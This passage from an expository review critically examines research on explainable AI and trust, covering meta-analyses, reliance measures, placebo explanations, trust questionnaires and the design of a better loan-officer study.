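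The comparison is only suggestive, because it isn't clear that all 90 studies tested the effect of giving people explanations. In some, the same people may have rated both how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it. People who like a system tend to rate it highly on both, which would produce a correlation even if the explanations had no effect. The analysis also doesn't separate trust in good systems from trust in bad ones, so it doesn't show whether the extra trust was appropriate.

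The choice of studies raises other doubts. Atf and Lewis started with 1,305 search results, which is the sum of the hits from three overlapping databases. They excluded studies without the main statistical indicators, yet they report that 30 of the remaining 90 measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. They don't explain how they calculated correlations from qualitative data. They also describe 17 of the studies as focused on data governance and ethics, and such studies seem unlikely to include experiments on explanations.

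Atf and Lewis report different results for the same analysis, with a correlation of 0.196 and a test statistic of 17.1 in the table but 0.194 and 7.7 in the text. The difference between the correlations is trivial, but the smaller test statistic would imply an interval about twice as wide as the one they report.

Even if all the figures were right, the average would be a poor guide to any one system. Atf and Lewis's estimate of the variation between studies implies that the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. Their analysis suggests that explainability and trust usually go together to some extent, but it can't support a precise estimate of how much trust an explanation will add.

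### What researchers choose to measure

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 papers that report experiments, most of them from 20 leading journals and conferences on information systems and human–computer interaction. It doesn't average their results, so it is more useful for showing what the experiments measured and left out than for estimating the overall effect of explanations.

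The earliest experiment they found dates from 2001 and studied an older kind of AI that worked from stored expert knowledge. There were few others until 2018, when the number rose quickly. Most of the papers came from human–computer interaction, which Nauta's twelve conferences didn't cover. To some extent, one group of researchers invents explanation methods and another tests them. This division makes the field's record look better than the counts of untested new methods suggest, but it also means a method can spread widely before anyone tries it on users.

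Trust was among the outcomes researchers studied most. Many of the experiments found that explanations raised trust, though a few found that they had no effect or lowered it. Reinhard and colleagues note that explanations tended to bring no benefit, or even to reduce trust, when the AI's accuracy was low or medium. They present this as a drawback, but lower trust in an inaccurate system can equally be a success.

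Most of the experiments that measured whether people followed the AI's advice found that explanations made them follow it more. Far fewer measured whether people then did the task better, and those results conflicted. Reinhard and colleagues also say that researchers often overlook error detection or treat it separately. The experiments therefore provide much more evidence about whether explanations make AI more acceptable to users, which matters to companies selling it, than about whether a loan officer would notice a bad score.

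In many of the experiments, researchers replaced a working AI with imaginary scenarios, mock-ups or a person secretly playing the part of the system. This let them control how often the "AI" was right, so they could compare groups more cleanly. But a mock-up makes only the mistakes its designers thought of, and it has no underlying model for its explanations to misdescribe. Both limitations would tend to make explanations look more useful than they are in practice. Only a minority of the studies took place outside an online experiment. Very few tested more than one kind of explanation together, although a loan officer might well want an attribution, a few similar past cases and the chance to ask a question.

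## How trust and understanding are measured

Researchers who evaluate an explanation can run a calculation on the model, ask people for their opinion, quiz them about the model, or watch them make decisions. These methods often produce different results for the same explanation, so both praise and criticism of explainable AI depend on which method a study used.

| Kind of measure | Example for the loan model | What it can show | What it leaves open |
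|---|---|---|---|
| Computed score | Hide the input that the explanation ranks first and record how far the score moves | Whether the explanation matches the model | Whether anyone understands it or decides better with it |
| Self-report | Ask loan officers how far they trust the model | How people feel about the model | Whether the model deserves that trust, and what people do |
| Test of understanding | Ask officers to predict the model's next score | Whether people can anticipate the model | Whether they will notice its mistakes |
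| Behaviour | Record which scores officers follow and which they override | Whether decisions improve | Why they improve, and whether other users would benefit |

The refused applicant's attributions (−0.12 for missed payments, −0.10 for debt and +0.04 for income) show how a computed score works. Hiding the payment record raises the applicant's expected score from 0.42 to 0.58, a change of 0.16. Hiding debt changes it by 0.14, and hiding income changes it by 0.04. The explanation passes the test because it ranks the inputs in the same order as these changes, while one that ranked income first would fail.

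A developer can test explanations by hiding inputs, and can do this for thousands of cases without recruiting participants. But this test favours methods such as SHAP, which also work by hiding inputs.

Behavioural measures need care too. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies, several of which used "weight of advice":

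weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a loan officer puts the risk of default at 30%, sees the model's estimate of 50% and settles on 45%, the weight given to the model's estimate is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. The weight would be the same whether the model was right or wrong, so it measures how much the officer relied on the model but not whether that reliance was appropriate. Some researchers also use "trust" to mean both an attitude and a behaviour. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) counts both people's ratings and their switches to the model's answer as measures of trust.

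Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, looked for experiments since 2018 that distinguished between following good advice and following bad advice. They found 22, of which 20 had novices as participants. Explanations and other interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven of the studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

### When people trust the less useful explanation

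Asking people to predict a model's output is a "proxy task", a convenient substitute for the decision the model is supposed to support. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether it is a good substitute. They showed people photographs of 24 meals, with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether each meal was high in fat. The AI was right 75% of the time. Each explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

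In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers with both kinds of explanation.

| Task and measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
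| Real decision: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decision: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test found no difference between the two explanations. In the real decision, people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but they caught more of its mistakes when it showed similar meals. A company that chose by its users' ratings would therefore have picked the version with which they missed more mistakes.

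Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a real decision can skip it. A third study, in which 11 people thought aloud while making the real decision, supports this. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them think harder about the explanations. Thinking aloud may also have contributed to the success of past cases in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where all participants did it.

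The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. Their evidence that explanations helped overall is weaker. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's answers. But the statistical test treated 2,016 answers as independent even though they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom had no explanations.

### Explanations with no content

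People may trust a system just because it offers something that looks like an explanation. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) takes this idea from an experiment at a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to copy a few pages first, 60% of people agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new, 93% agreed.

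Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people with IT backgrounds to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. A mock-up app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations. The second got empty explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third learned how certain the app was of its recommendations and that it calculated the mother's calorie and nutritional needs.

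| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With ten people in each group, these results are only suggestive. One of the empty explanations also included a promise that following the recommendation would give the best result. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise.

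Other experiments show that poor explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and found that fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate it had been in use.

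Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments give one group an empty explanation, as drug trials give one group a placebo. Comparing people who get an explanation with people who get none can't separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of being given any reason at all. Villa, Welsch and Denisova (2024) write in *Evaluating Interactive AI* that expectations of AI can have a similar effect by themselves.

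### The illusion of understanding

People often think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested for it with SHAP explanations of loan decisions. Their 107 online participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a predicted risk of default. They rated their understanding of the model five times, on a scale from 1 to 7:

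| When they gave the rating | Average |
|---|---|
| After studying the predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After studying the SHAP explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

Six of the questions asked people to place a borrower's predicted risk in one of five bands, and two asked them to pick the highest or lowest risk out of three. Guessing would give 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.87 right answers on average, and the participants averaged 2.66. After learning their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

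Many studies, including the one by Truss and colleagues on chatbot descriptions, collect a rating right after the explanation and measure nothing afterward. If this experiment had done the same, its result would have looked like a success.

In a parallel moderated study of 40 people, ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after participants had to write down how the model worked. The same request made little difference online, where participants had spent less than four minutes with the explanations, compared with nearly ten in the moderated study. Writing an answer may therefore expose the illusion only if people put some effort into it.

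The experiment doesn't show whether SHAP taught people anything, because everyone who took the test had seen explanations. People who saw only the predictions might have done just as well. Bad marks would also lower most people's confidence, even if they had understood a fair amount. And the apartment experiments showed that people who can predict a model's output don't necessarily catch its errors.

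### Why distrust may need its own scale

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Jian, Bisantz and Drury designed the most popular one in 2000 for automated systems in general. It has seven statements about trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five about distrust. Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust because the two had a correlation of about −0.95 in their data. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all twelve. They also tend to replace "system" with "AI" without checking that the questionnaire still works.

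Scharowski and colleagues tested a trust questionnaire with 1,485 people. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One video showed a good AI and the other a bad one. The bad chatbot stated that 50 was bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The questionnaire passed the most basic test, which is whether people score a good AI higher than a bad one. Average trust was 4.57 out of 7 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one.

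The researchers then compared two statistical models of the answers, one with a single scale and one with separate scales for trust and distrust. The single-scale model scored 0.887 and the two-scale model 0.952 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is acceptable. They scored 0.157 and 0.103, respectively, on a measure of error that should be below 0.06. The two-scale model fit clearly better, although its error was still too high.

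Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, partly because everyone saw both a good AI and a bad one. The AI's quality accounted for 45% of the variation in trust and 41% of the variation in distrust. Without that shared influence, the correlation is weaker:

(−0.70 + √(0.45 × 0.41)) ÷ √(0.55 × 0.59) ≈ −0.47

So among people who saw an AI of the same quality, trust would be a rather poor predictor of distrust.

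A single score can also hide important differences. Someone who has never used a chatbot might answer 2 to all twelve statements, while someone who happily uses one to write poems but checks every scientific reference it gives might answer 6 to all twelve. With the distrust answers reversed, they score 3.7 and 4.3, both close to the middle of the scale. The first person has no opinion yet, while the second has learned when to be careful, which is what XAI is supposed to teach.

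However, the five distrust items could group together even if distrust were only low trust, because people may respond differently to negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this and don't consider the question settled. Their participants also watched videos of AI instead of using it.

Newer questionnaires are designed for generative AI. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a questionnaire with four scales, including one for perceived risk. Its overall score correlates at 0.44 with how often people say they use such systems. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) reports good internal consistency for its two scales, meaning that people answer related statements in similar ways. Neither result shows that people with higher scores accept more right answers than wrong ones.

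A questionnaire can also make explanations appear to increase trust by treating them as part of trust. The candidate statements in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) covered whether an AI explains its outputs and gives traceable sources. If such statements count towards a trust score, adding an explanation can raise the score even when people don't believe the AI any more than before.

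### When scoring and wording flatter the explanation

The way researchers count answers can also produce a favourable result. For *MetaExplainer*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) built a system that answers questions about a diabetes model in plain language, and recruited 20 students and researchers to evaluate it. They report that over 90% responded positively on whether it helped them build trust in the AI.

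The cited table counts neutral answers as positive, so random answers on a five-point scale would be "positive" 60% of the time. None of the statements in the table is about trust. The statements cover whether the explanation was complete, detailed and useful, and whether it helped people understand the AI. For explanations based on past cases, the average answer on understanding was 3.00, which is neutral, yet the table classes 93% of respondents as positive.

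Another table includes a statement about confidence in the system. Only 33% of respondents were neutral or better, so two-thirds disagreed with it. The highest figure, 93%, is for wanting to know more about what the AI did, which could equally mean that the explanations had left people unsatisfied. The "overall positive" figure of 67% is the average of all nine statements in the table, so the high score for curiosity offsets the low score for confidence. The percentages also match 15 respondents rather than 20, since 14 out of 15 is 93.3% and no whole number out of 20 gives 93%.

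Chari and colleagues say that people hesitated to use the system for decisions. They also report a faithfulness of 0.71 for the SHAP attributions but only 25% for the written explanations, which are what people read.

Wording causes similar problems in medicine. One statement that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collected, "CORONET helps me in making safe clinical decisions on patient management", invites doctors to agree that a tool called CORONET works. Researchers in another study asked doctors whether a tool had improved their accuracy, which can be measured directly. Others asked how closely a heatmap matched the doctor's own judgment, which tests whether the heatmap is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

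One study used better questions, asking people how the explanations came across when the AI agreed with them and when it disagreed, and whether this affected their trust. That wording allows for the possibility that trust fell. Small samples are another problem, since about half of the purely quantitative studies in the review had 16 participants or fewer.

### Aims other than accuracy

Some defenders of XAI would object to judging explanations only by whether they improve decisions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for DARPA's programme, describes Ed Felten's argument that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its decisions fit a legal or moral code. Someone refused a loan can reasonably want to know this even if the explanation would never change the lender's accuracy. Explanations can also help people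 learn, or show them that the lender took their case seriously.

Far fewer studies have addressed these aims. Of the 82 healthcare studies, 50 concerned decision support, nine concerned learning about the subject, and only one concerned auditing a model.

Explanations should be tested against the purpose they are meant to serve. If a bird-identification app gives explanations to teach people to recognise birds, researchers can take the app away after a month and check whether people who saw explanations identify more birds than people who saw only the names. If explanations are meant to make lenders accountable, researchers can check whether applicants contest faulty refusals more often than sound ones.

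For dignity, asking applicants how they feel is appropriate because their feelings are part of what matters. But an empty explanation might make them feel just as respected as a real one, without the lender treating them any better, so somebody also has to check that the explanation is true. On the view that applicants are owed an explanation whatever its effects, the relevant tests are whether the explanation is faithful and whether they can understand it.

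### A more convincing study

A better test of the loan model would use a lender's officers. One group would see only the model's score, a second would see the score with an empty explanation, and a third would see the score with the real one. A fourth group would work without the model, to show whether officers and model together do better than either alone. The applications would be real past cases, with the model's mistakes included at their usual rate. Researchers would record every decision to separate accepting right scores from correcting wrong ones, and would also measure trust and distrust.

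The researchers would have to avoid changing the behaviour they were studying. Asking officers for a first verdict before showing the score makes reliance easier to measure, but it also makes them think harder. The researchers could ask only half of each group for a first verdict and compare the halves.

The study would need to be fairly large. If officers correct 30% of the model's wrong scores without explanations, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 40% with them, they need about 350 wrong scores in each group. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the model is right 80% of the time, each group would have to review about 1,750 applications, or about 40 for each of 45 officers. The actual number would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

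The study should also last for months, since officers may read explanations carefully in the first week and ignore them by the tenth. Partway through, the researchers could switch to a less accurate model to see which group notices first. Mueller and colleagues add that reports should describe the participants, instructions, tasks and control conditions in full.

The brain-scan trial already met several of these requirements, but it had no empty explanations and did not follow doctors in their daily work.

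Lending decisions are also hard to evaluate because a lender finds out whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. Researchers can therefore use past cases to test whether loan officers catch bad approvals, but not whether they catch unfair refusals. To find out whether the applicant who scored 0.42 would have repaid, the lender would have to grant some loans despite the model's recommendation to refuse them.
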